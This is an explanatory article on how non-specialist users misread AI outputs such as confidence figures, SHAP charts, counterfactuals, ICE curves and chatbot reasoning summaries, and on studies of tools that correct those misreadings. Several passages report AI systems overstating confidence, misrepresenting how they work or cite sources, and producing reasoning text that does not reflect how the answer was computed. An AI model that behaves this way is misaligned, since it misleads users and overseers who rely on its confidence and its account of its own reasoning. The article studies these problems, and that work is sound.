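# Explaining AI reasoning to non-specialist users: how outputs are misread and what standard formats, shared vocabulary and calibration sessions do about it

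## What an AI system shows its users and what they must infer

AI systems may show their results as a credit score, a risk percentage, a word such as "likely", a chart of the factors behind a decision, or a page of text that looks like someone thinking aloud. Most people who receive these results are non-specialist users, meaning people with no training in machine learning who use an AI output or are affected by it. A doctor or a judge can be a non-specialist user. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, study what these users take an output to mean, how far that differs from what the output can support, and what narrows the gap.

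In an invented example, someone tells a chatbot that their refrigerator hums but no longer cools. The chatbot replies that the cause is a faulty start relay, a small part that gets the compressor going, and adds "80% likely". A collapsed panel above the reply opens to show the text "Compared common causes, ruled out a refrigerant leak, checked the manual". A link below the reply leads to the manufacturer's manual.

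The 80% could mean that eight in ten refrigerators with these symptoms have a bad relay, or that the chatbot is right eight times in ten when it gives that figure, whatever the appliance. Or it could be a turn of phrase, included because repair advice often gives a rough number. "Ruled out a refrigerant leak" might describe a step that shaped the answer, or it might only be a sentence in the text that came before the answer. A hurried owner might conclude that there is no leak, although nobody has looked at the refrigerator. The manual might be the source of the diagnosis, a document that happens to support it, or further reading.

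### The kinds of output

A score is a number on a scale that the system's makers chose, and it need not be a probability. The American credit score VantageScore 3.0 runs from 300 to 850, and a score of 700 does not mean a 70% chance of anything. A confidence figure or word ("80%", "probably") expresses how likely the answer is to be right. In older predictive systems, such a figure usually comes out of the calculation. A language model can also write one as it writes any other words. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models asked to state their confidence often overstate it, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge.

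A local explanation accounts for one output in one case. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used three common types, all for a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit:

- A feature importance chart has a bar for each fact about the applicant, whose length and direction show how much that fact pushed this applicant's score up or down.
- A counterfactual names a change to the application that would have led to a different outcome.
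- An individual conditional expectation curve traces how this applicant's score would move if one fact varied and the others stayed put.

Each of the three explanations lets a reader answer only certain questions, and those questions are its scope. A counterfactual does not show which fact counted most. None of the three describes how the model treats applicants in general. A reader would need a global explanation for that.

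Language models introduced more kinds of output. Many now write a long intermediate text, called the reasoning text, before their final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A reasoning summary is a shorter, rewritten version of it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, to justify or account for it, as when a user asks "why do you say that?" and the chatbot composes a reason. A source link points to a web page or file.

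### What the main chatbots display

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep the raw reasoning text from their users and offer, at most, a summary.

When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, which lets Claude reason at length before replying, it showed users the raw reasoning, partly on the grounds that people who can observe how Claude thinks can more easily understand and check its answers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current guide for developers, no setting now returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary, written by a different model from the one that answers. Most newer models return no summary by default, so an app that another company builds on one of them shows no reasoning unless its developer asks for it. In Claude's own chat app, an expandable "Thinking" section shows a summary, according to *Using extended thinking*, an Anthropic help page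 written for the Claude 4 models. The summary sometimes breaks off, with a message that the rest is unavailable, when safety systems have flagged the content. The page recommends opening the section to understand how Claude reached its conclusion. Users who do so are reading one model's summary of another model's reasoning. The developer guide describes the summary as preserving the key ideas, but users can't check this because they can't see the original.

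ChatGPT works in a similar way. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing raw reasoning to the public and cites ChatGPT's own practice, in which a summariser model reviews the text and blocks harmful content. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary is a paragraph long and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence without it. A reader can learn something about tone from that summary, but not where the answer came from. Since October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 has also been able to begin answering while it is still thinking and add findings later, so a user may have read and acted on the first part before the reasoning ends.

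Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the "thought summaries" available to developers, which are condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Google removed the lengthy thought process from view in the Gemini app. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes the product manager Logan Kilpatrick, who called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that a "very small" share of people read thoughts in the app. If Kilpatrick is right about the share, most users judge an answer by its wording and perhaps its links.

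Users also cannot assume that a linked source supports the response or was used to write it. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says only that links may lead to content related to parts of the response, and some responses have no links. An older Google feature searched the web for statements similar to Gemini's, and *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* said the link it provided was "not necessarily" what Gemini had used. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect and tells users to open the source and see whether it supports the answer. Yet in August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported that the Sources button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu, which adds a click to the check OpenAI recommends.

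OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users that the model may express high confidence even in incorrect answers, so a firm tone is not evidence that an answer is correct. Since September 2026, paying ChatGPT users in the United States have also been able to connect their VantageScore credit score and get what OpenAI describes as personalised insights into what is affecting it. The number comes from a credit-scoring system and the commentary from a chatbot, but a user could easily assume that both come from the same calculation.

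### From model to action

An AI system affects outcomes in four steps: the model computes an output, the system displays some of it, the user interprets what is on the screen, and the user acts.

Errors can enter at each stage. In the refrigerator case, the relay may be fine, or the 80% may be too high; both would be errors in the computing. Display can introduce errors even when the computing went well. Suppose the reasoning text contained the sentence "a leak is less common, though only a pressure test would exclude it", and the summariser turned this into "ruled out a refrigerant leak". The user would not see the doubt expressed in the reasoning text.

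People with different backgrounds can interpret the same output differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier fieldwork in which business analysts took a system's accuracy score to show whether it performed well or badly overall, while data scientists considered which kinds of error lay behind the score. In the paper's own experiment, people with and without a background in AI watched three robots carry out identical actions and explain them in different ways. One robot gave only the numbers that determined its moves. Both groups trusted those numbers more than was warranted, but for different reasons. The paper argues that developers tend to design explanations as if for people like themselves.

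Acting is a separate step because good understanding does not guarantee a good decision. An owner who correctly reads 80% as leaving a one-in-five chance of error may still order the relay because they cannot test for a leak. Another owner may misunderstand everything on the screen and still end up with a cold refrigerator because the relay happened to be broken. Outcomes alone are therefore weak evidence of whether people understood. The remedies also differ by step. Fixed formats and standard notices change what the system displays, while shared vocabulary and practice sessions mainly change how people interpret it.

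### Faithful, plausible, and understood

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output and plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and it can be either one without the other. If the chatbot chose the relay because the owner's wording resembled hundreds of forum posts that ended with a new relay, an explanation that described eliminating causes one by one would be plausible but unfaithful. A complete printout of the model's internal calculations would be faithful but useless to the owner. A faithful explanation doesn't make the answer right, but it may help a reader spot the mistake in a wrong one.

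Explanations that an AI system gives after it has answered are open to doubt. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works when someone asks, including how it cites sources. Researchers have found that reasoning text can also fail to reflect the computation behind the answer, even though it looks more reliable because it comes before the answer.

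A second distinction is between understanding an explanation and understanding the model. Understanding an explanation means knowing what it conveys and what it leaves open, while understanding the model means knowing how the system behaves, for instance well enough to predict its output on a new case. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a credit applicant who reads a feature importance chart correctly but draws a conclusion about the model that the chart does not support. The applicant identifies the facts with the longest bars, then notices a bar pointing downward and concludes that raising that figure would improve the score. But the bar shows only what the fact contributed at its present value, and the score might rise or fall if the value went up. A person can also understand exactly what a local explanation covers and know, correctly, that most of the model remains obscure to them.

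### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a system attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. People can be tested the same way, by asking how sure they are of their answers and counting how often they are right.

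Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a system can have it without calibration, or the reverse. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, of which 65 are right. The first attaches 65% to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a reader choose which answers to believe. The second attaches 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one. It is very badly calibrated, since none of the answers at 85% is right, but a reader who knew the pattern could sort the answers without error.

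Designers who display confidence figures often hope to calibrate users' trust and improve their decisions. In an experiment summarised by Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the figures calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell correct outputs from incorrect ones with similar confidence figures.

### Overreliance and underreliance

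Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The table continues the example of 100 answers, 65 of them right, with an invented reader who accepts 80 of the 100.

| | AI answer is right | AI answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepts it | 58 (appropriate) | 22 (overreliance) |
| Reader rejects it | 7 (underreliance) | 13 (appropriate) |

This reader accepted 22 of the 35 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 63%, and rejected 7 of the 65 right ones, an underreliance rate of 11%. The reader judged 71 of the 100 answers correctly, six more than someone who accepted every answer without reading it.

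A related measure is false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the proportion of wrong answers among those a user judged correct. Here it is 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. The overreliance rate has the same numerator, but its denominator is all the AI's wrong answers rather than all the answers the user judged correct. Neither measure is enough alone. As Palod and colleagues point out, a user can keep false trust low by judging almost everything wrong. False trust also depends on how accurate the AI is. If a system is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts every answer has a false trust of only 5% but catches no errors.

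### Why asking people is not enough

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask users whether they trust the system or whether the explanation satisfied them, but their answers do not measure understanding. People tend to believe they know how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth", and a simple, well-designed explanation can strengthen this illusion. Ehsan and colleagues cite an experiment in which placebo explanations, which contained no justification, still led people to trust a system. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

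Behaviour is better evidence, but a crude measure of it can also mislead. One common measure, Weight on Advice, records how far people move from their own first estimate towards the AI's. According to Palod and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues object that it does not capture whether people can tell good advice from bad, and propose scoring reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately. To find out whether people understood an explanation, rather than whether they relied on the answer well, researchers must ask about its content and include some questions that the explanation cannot settle. Xuan and colleagues tested 316 online participants on what the explanation conveyed and on whether they could recognise a conclusion that it did not support.

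## How readers draw conclusions an explanation does not support

One applicant in the study by Xuan and colleagues, called Alex, wants a higher credit card limit. An AI system scores him 31 out of 100. Approval requires 50, so the lender turns him down.

The system is a small neural network that uses six facts about each applicant, known in machine learning as features: how much of their available credit they have used, how long ago they last applied for credit, what share of their payments they made on time, how long ago they last paid late, what share of their loans they still owe money on, and how many loans they have had. Alex might have four questions about his score. Which features affected it most? Did the current value of a particular feature raise or lower the score? Would increasing that value raise or lower the score? What could he change to reach 50?

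The researchers explained Alex's score with a feature importance chart, a counterfactual and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. None of these explanations supports answers to all four questions because of how software produces each one, a process the reader cannot see.

### How SHAP divides up a score

The feature importance chart came from SHAP, a method based on an idea from game theory that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Suppose the average applicant scores 50. Alex scores 31, and SHAP divides the 19-point difference among his features. There is no obvious way to divide it, because features can act together. For example, a poor payment record may lower an applicant's score more if they also have many loans. How much a feature appears to lower the score then depends on which other features the calculation has already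 taken into account.

SHAP deals with this by averaging over every order. It starts from the average score, brings in Alex's features one at a time, and records how far the expected score moves as each one comes in. A feature's contribution is its average movement over all the possible orders, of which there are 720 for six features. In symbols:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

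Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected score when feature i is added. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

An invented model has only two features, payment record and number of loans, and its average score is 50. The expected score is 40 given Alex's payment record alone, 46 given his number of loans alone, and 31 given both. If the payment record is added first, it lowers the score by 10 points and the loans lower it by 9. If the loans are added first, they lower it by 4 and the payment record lowers it by 15. Averaging the two orders gives −12.5 for the payment record and −6.5 for the loans, and 50 − 12.5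 − 6.5 = 31. Alex can see from bars showing these averages that both features lowered his score and that his payment record lowered it more.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the points has three properties they wanted, including that the contributions add up exactly to the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given and that somebody has to choose it. The proof can still make a SHAP chart seem like the only correct one. For example, someone who paid late last month probably has a lower on-time payment rate. The developer can choose a v that respects that link or one that treats the features as independent, which is simpler and which Lundberg and Lee offer as an approximation. The two choices can produce different bars for the same applicant and model, and the chart may not show which one the developer made.

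### How software makes counterfactuals and ICE curves

A counterfactual starts from the outcome the applicant wanted. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a lender that refused a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change to the facts that would have changed the result. They wanted explanations that people could act on without understanding how the model works. They also noted that one decision can have several counterfactuals, and that the smallest change may not be the most useful if the person cannot make it. For Alex, the software looks for the smallest set of changes that would bring his score to 50. That answers his question about what to change, provided he makes all the changes together.

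*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE curves. To draw one for Alex, the software varies one of his six features across its range and plots the model's score at each value. The curve shows how raising that value would change his score, which is what he asked, and if it reaches 50, it also shows one change that would be enough.

Xuan and colleagues count ICE curves as answering the question of what Alex could change. This slightly overstates what their interviewees understood, because the interviewees assumed they could add the gains from several curves. Each curve holds the other features fixed, so the sum can be wrong when features interact. In their later online experiment, they asked only about changing a single feature.

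### What nine people read into the charts

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. The participants studied each explanation for two minutes, answered the four questions using only that explanation, and described how they had reached each answer. The table shows which questions each explanation supports and, for the rest, how many participants worked out an answer anyway.

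| Question | Feature importance chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | Supported | Unsupported; 7 of 9 inferred it | Unsupported; 9 of 9 inferred it |
| Did this value push the score up or down? | Supported | Unsupported; 4 of 9 inferred it | Unsupported; 6 of 9 inferred it |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | Unsupported; 4 of 9 inferred it | Unsupported; 1 of 9 inferred it | Supported |
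| What could Alex change to reach 50? | Unsupported; 3 of 9 inferred it | Supported | Supported |

Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it lacked what they were looking for, they rarely concluded that the information was missing, and instead reasoned from an assumption about how the explanation worked. P1 saw three features with negative contributions, assumed their values must be low, and concluded that "we need to increase them". P6 reasoned in the opposite direction, assuming that if the counterfactual required a feature to increase, its current value must have hurt the score. Seven participants thought the features in the counterfactual must be the most important. All nine ranked features by the slope or shape of the ICE curves and expected the same trends to hold for other applicants.

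These are sensible guesses, and some will turn out right. P1's rule would work if the applicant's value for a feature were below average and the model rewarded higher values. Where the rule fails is easiest to see in a linear model, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the applicant's value minus the average. Suppose each loan subtracts 2 points, the average applicant has had four loans, and Alex has had seven. His loans contribute −2 × (7 − 4) = −6 points. If he follows P1's rule and takes out an eighth, he loses another 2 points.

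The same formula explains the other two mistakes. A steep curve means a large weight, but even the feature with the steepest curve contributes nothing to Alex's score if his value is exactly average, because the distance is then zero. If his payment record is better than average, it contributes positively, but improving it further might still be the easiest way to reach 50.

In a model that is not linear, the rule can fail even if Alex also checks whether his value is above or below average. For example, two models might use only the number of loans, in a population where equal numbers of people have had two, three, four, five and six.

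| Number of loans | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 80 | 70 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Score from model B | 25 | 35 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

Two models, A and B, both have an average score of 50 and give an applicant with four loans a score of 40. SHAP gives the loans a contribution of −10 in each model, so the two charts would be identical. But a fifth loan would lower the applicant's score to 35 in model A and raise it to 70 in model B.

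Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers SHAP and other methods whose contributions add up to the gap between the score and the average. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for turning contributions into advice about direction can guarantee better results than guessing. The result does not apply to linear models, and it describes only the worst case, so they also looked at averages. In one very simple family of curves, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP was little better than guessing for predicting whether an increase or a decrease in a feature would raise the output. They advised settling on the question first and then querying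 the model repeatedly with changed inputs. An ICE curve does roughly this for the question of direction.

### Why adding the right explanation was not enough

Showing Alex all three charts would fill in what each one leaves out, but it might not solve his problem. In the next stage of the interviews, Xuan and colleagues put the three explanations side by side in a dashboard and asked the four questions again. The dashboard had all the necessary information, but people tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for every question.

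P1 had used the ICE curves to rank the features. When the feature importance chart seemed to agree, P1 took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. P6 thought the number of loans had helped Alex because he was at the peak of that curve, and took the counterfactual as support because it left the number of loans unchanged. P7 could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the feature importance chart, so ignored it and kept reading everything from the curves. The extra charts made P1's and P6's mistaken readings seem better supported to them than before.

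The researchers then tried a chatbot. A language model worked out what a person wanted to know and chose a suitable explanation, which conventional software then calculated. Participants found information more easily this way, but they often still misread the explanations. P1, who was looking at a chart of what had affected Alex's score, received a chart of what mattered across all applicants and could not understand why the order was different. P8 read about feature importance but still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. P7 asked why the curves could not give a ranking and said they would rather keep using the curves.

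According to Xuan and colleagues, the chatbot answered each question without mentioning that the person had misread the earlier chart. P7 learned that another chart ranked the features, but not why a steep curve does not. This account is plausible, but it comes from nine conversations in which people picked their own explanation and asked their own questions, so it doesn't show how often such a chatbot would fail.

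### Hidden details and readers' habits

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", a term from software development. There, an abstraction is a simple interface to complicated machinery, and it leaks when a user has to know about the machinery to avoid a mistake. The SHAP chart hides a comparison with the average applicant. Alex can ignore that comparison when he asks what lowered his score, but he needs it when he asks what to change. So the same chart can be good for one question and leaky for another. On this view, the chart and the reader both contribute to the misreading, because the chart leaves out a detail the question depends on and the reader supplies one.

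People who overestimate how well they understand an explanation are likely to draw conclusions it does not support. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this kind of overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and then to write out how the devices worked. Many lowered their ratings after the attempt. Readers who overestimate their grasp of a chart in the same way have little reason to ask what it leaves out.

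An earlier experiment fits this account. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in Britain four types of explanation for a prediction of disease risk. They used two kinds of model simple enough to inspect directly, so that inaccurate explanations could not be the cause of any misreading. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one of the statements but not the other.

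When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of people were right with a decision surface, a chart of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary, and 68% were right with a chart of overall feature importance. Fewer were right with counterfactuals (53%) or a display of the model itself (50%). When the explanation did not give enough information, people did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not tell. The decision surface and the feature importance chart were among the explanations from which people most often drew unsupported conclusions. Participants who correctly judged more of the answerable statements were no better at recognising the unanswerable ones.

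Xuan and colleagues also asked participants in the 2023 study how confident they were. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, but on the unsettled ones, people who were wrong were more confident. This reversal was clear for feature importance and the display of the model, and less clear for the other two explanations. Confidence was therefore misleading in the cases where a reliable warning of error would have helped most. Some of the gap between the two kinds of statement may come from the format, since people taking a test can be reluctant to choose "cannot infer". But reluctance alone would not explain why the gap varied so much from one explanation to another.

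Readers also generalise from one case. The 2023 paper describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people took explanations of single predictions as accounts of the whole model, much as all nine interviewees did with Alex's curves. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a higher value of one feature raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it for the rest, depending on another feature. When they fitted a model to these data, its curves for individual cases rose for some and fell for others, while the average curve was nearly flat. A reader who saw only one case's curve would be wrong about roughly half of the others, and one who saw only the average would think the feature did not matter.

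Readers can also infer too much from numbers. In the robot experiment by Ehsan and colleagues, the screen showed the robot's estimates of how worthwhile each possible move was, but the numbers had no labels and participants did not know what they meant. Some of the 83 people without a background in AI took their own confusion as evidence of the robot's ability. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." The 96 students on an AI course found this robot harder to understand than one that only announced its moves, but still ranked it as more intelligent. They thought that numbers implied an algorithm, and that they could use the numbers to find faults later even if they couldn't make sense of them now. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, but the numbers could not show why one move was worth more than another, which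 someone looking for a fault would need to know.

All of the robots were running the same algorithm, so the numbers did not indicate a more intelligent robot. Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, not comprehension, and they compared students with online workers, who may differ in other ways. Still, the students also filled in what was missing, but they drew on what they had learned in their course. General education about AI therefore seems unlikely to be enough to stop people like P1 from misreading a chart.

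### Correcting the misreading

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to fill the gap that readers are most likely to fill wrongly by themselves. The two should overlap enough for a reader to see how they are connected, but not so much that the second repeats the first. The paper argues that stating an explanation's limits next to it would not go far enough, because an explanation leaves out so much that a full list would overwhelm readers, and a warning doesn't tell them what they wanted to know.

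The 2025 paper gives the example of a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature importance chart might show cholesterol as the biggest factor, and the patient might conclude that lowering it would be enough. The counterfactual might instead recommend slightly lower blood pressure and a little more exercise. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think cholesterol hardly matters. Together, the two explanations show what contributed most and what would change the result. The paper did not test this combination on people, and the dashboard interviews suggest that simply placing two charts together could backfire.

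The Explanation Navigator, the chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built after the interviews, combines a second explanation with a correction. It borrows from research on how people give up misconceptions. Teachers have more success when they name the mistaken idea, explain why it is wrong and offer a replacement than when they present only the correct information. When a user who is looking at an explanation asks a question, the Navigator goes through four steps:

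1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer.
3. If not, it says so and describes the relevant limit.
4. It then shows an explanation that can support an answer, and says why that one is suitable.

If Alex were looking at his ICE curves and asked which feature mattered most, the Navigator would tell him that each curve comes from varying one feature while the others stay fixed, so the curves do not measure how much each feature contributed to his result of 31. It would then show the SHAP chart alongside the ICE curves so that he could compare them. If the explanation on screen already suits the question, the Navigator answers without bringing up another.

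A language model handles the conversation, using reference entries that the researchers wrote for each type of explanation. Each entry covers the explanation's purpose, how software makes it and what it cannot show. Conventional code calculates the charts. Even so, when the researchers checked 100 of the users' questions, the system had picked the right tool for only 83.

### The experiment with 316 people

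To test the Navigator, Xuan and colleagues assigned online participants to either feature importance charts or ICE curves, and then to one of three groups. One group saw the explanation with a short note on what it showed. Another could also question a version of the chatbot that described limits but did not offer a second explanation. The third used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, without the chatbot. Four questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", an option on every question.

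| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, outside its scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE, outside its scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The results in the first column are very low. For feature importance, choosing answers at random would have got about 28% of the out-of-scope questions right. The results also address the concern that people in the interviews may have guessed because they were asked to answer every question. Here they could say that they couldn't tell, but they mostly did not.

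Stating the limits helped, and adding a second explanation helped further, with the larger extra gain for ICE curves. With feature importance, people also did better on questions that could be answered from the explanation, scoring 67.6% without a chatbot, 79.2% with limits stated and 80.4% with the full Navigator. This suggests that they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their scores on these questions. The second explanation made no reliable difference here, as expected, since both chatbots answer such questions in the same way.

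The published figures for feature importance are slightly inconsistent. With four questions of one kind and six of the other, 67.6% and 28.7% should average 44.3%, not 49.3%, and the Navigator's overall result should be 71.6%. The improvement is about 27 points with either set of figures.

Most of this did not show up in participants' own ratings. They did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand with the Navigator than without it. Those who heard only about the limits of the feature importance chart understood it better than people who had no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction might well remove the statement of limits.

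The experiment does not show how much of the benefit would carry over to ordinary use. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each practice applicant. Their instructions were to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and included suggested questions. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. Some of their advantage over that group may therefore come from extra practice and a hint about what the test would cover. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable, because their users had similar instructions and spent a similar amount of time. But the Navigator only responds to questions, so it would not help a customer who misreads a chart and closes the page without asking any.

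People took the test right after the practice, so it doesn't show whether they would remember the limits a week later, when a different lender turned them down. The test did not include counterfactuals, which seven of the nine interviewees had misread as a ranking. Even with the Navigator, people missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions for feature importance and nearly two-fifths for ICE.

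The experiment also had no group that received a second explanation without a statement of limits. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the interviews had already suggested that the approach does not work. The case for the Navigator's third step, telling people why their reading was wrong, therefore rests partly on nine interviews. The experiment shows that a second explanation adds something to a statement of limits, but not how much it would achieve without one. A lender might prefer to give only the second explanation, since it would not have to point out what its own charts leave out.

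## Reasoning text and how the answer was actually produced

SHAP charts, counterfactuals and ICE curves each come from a known procedure, so researchers can work out which questions they answer. Reasoning text, which a language model writes before its final answer, comes with no such guarantee. It looks like a record of thought because it is in ordinary English, moves from the question towards the answer, and often contains phrases such as "wait" or "let me break this down". But developers have models write it mainly because it makes the final answers more accurate. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that some training methods reward only the final answer, so the text before it can take any form that helps.

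### How writing helps a model reach an answer

A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it performs a limited amount of calculation on all the text so far, meaning the user's question plus whatever it has already written. It adds the new token to the end and starts again. In symbols:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ is the text after k new tokens, M is the model's calculation, and ⊕ means adding the result to the end of the text. Only the text and what the model could work out again from it pass from one round to the next. A model that writes down intermediate results can therefore solve problems too big for a single round.

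Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever they expected to need after the next reset. They might do several sums in their head and write only the last result, or use private abbreviations. A visitor who read the finished board would see notes that had helped solve the problem, but much of the work would be missing and some notes might not mean what they seemed to.

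The Catalan numbers, which turn up in counting problems, illustrate the same point more exactly. They begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the results, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes the numbers one at a time needs the earlier ones to get to 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how it got there, because the list doesn't include the rule. Another program could work out two numbers per round and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would look wrong to us, but its calculations would still be correct.

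These examples show that text can help produce an answer without explaining it. They don't show how often that happens in real models, which learned from human writing and may use many words in their usual sense. The measurements are more mixed than Levy and colleagues' unqualified claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

In an experiment that Levy and colleagues cite, 80 graduates tried to identify which sentences in reasoning text led to which others, and mostly failed. A reader should at least be able to do this if the text works as an account of how the answer arose.

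The experiment defined dependence by deletion. Suppose a model has written sentences s₁, s₂ and so on, up to a target sentence sₖ. The experimenters removed one earlier sentence, sᵢ, kept everything else before the target, and had the model write the next sentence again:

s′ = G(question, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

G is the model writing one sentence. A second language model scored how similar s′ and sₖ were, from 1 to 10. If they differed substantially in meaning, sₖ depended on sᵢ. The experimenters turned off the randomness that normally varies a model's wording, so any difference came from deleting sᵢ.

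One of the problems concerned sheep. Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, the model works out Charleston's flock as 4 multiplied by 20. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences this depended on:

- Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle.
- The model will first note down the information given.
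- Seattle has 20 sheep.
- That is straightforward.

Most people who agreed on an answer picked the first, but the correct answer was the third. Without the sentence about Seattle's 20 sheep, the model began to write about finding Charleston's number so that it could find Toulouse's. Removing the sentence about "four times as many" made no such difference, probably because the model had repeated that fact immediately before the target.

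The test had 50 questions like this one, based on 15 school mathematics problems and reasoning text from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Participants also saw how the replacement sentence began, as a hint. They got 29% right on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best score was 48%. Degree level, a scientific background, frequent use of AI, familiarity with reasoning text and time spent on a question made no measurable difference.

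Pooling people's judgements helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was correct on ten of the 25 (40%). (The experiment's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Random guessing would get at least ten right about one time in fourteen. So when readers agreed on how the text fitted together, their agreement was not much evidence that they were right.

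Scores differed more between the two models than between any two groups of people. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen's. Guessing would have given about 25%, so something in Qwen's text was leading them to wrong answers.

### What deleting a sentence measures

A model can follow the reasoning and still get a low score on this test. The sheep calculation requires knowing that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle and that Seattle has 20. The deletion test counted only one of these facts as mattering, because the other appeared twice. If the experimenters had deleted both copies of the repeated fact, it might have mattered too. Deleting one sentence at a time identifies only information that the model could not get elsewhere in the text, so it can miss information that the calculation requires.

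The question format probably made this worse. Each question needed one sentence whose removal changed the target and three whose removal did not. When the text keeps restating the problem, those three can easily include sentences a person would rightly call essential to the argument.

In another problem in the test, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The model correctly calculates eight pairs at $8, or $64, and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed thought this question depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total.

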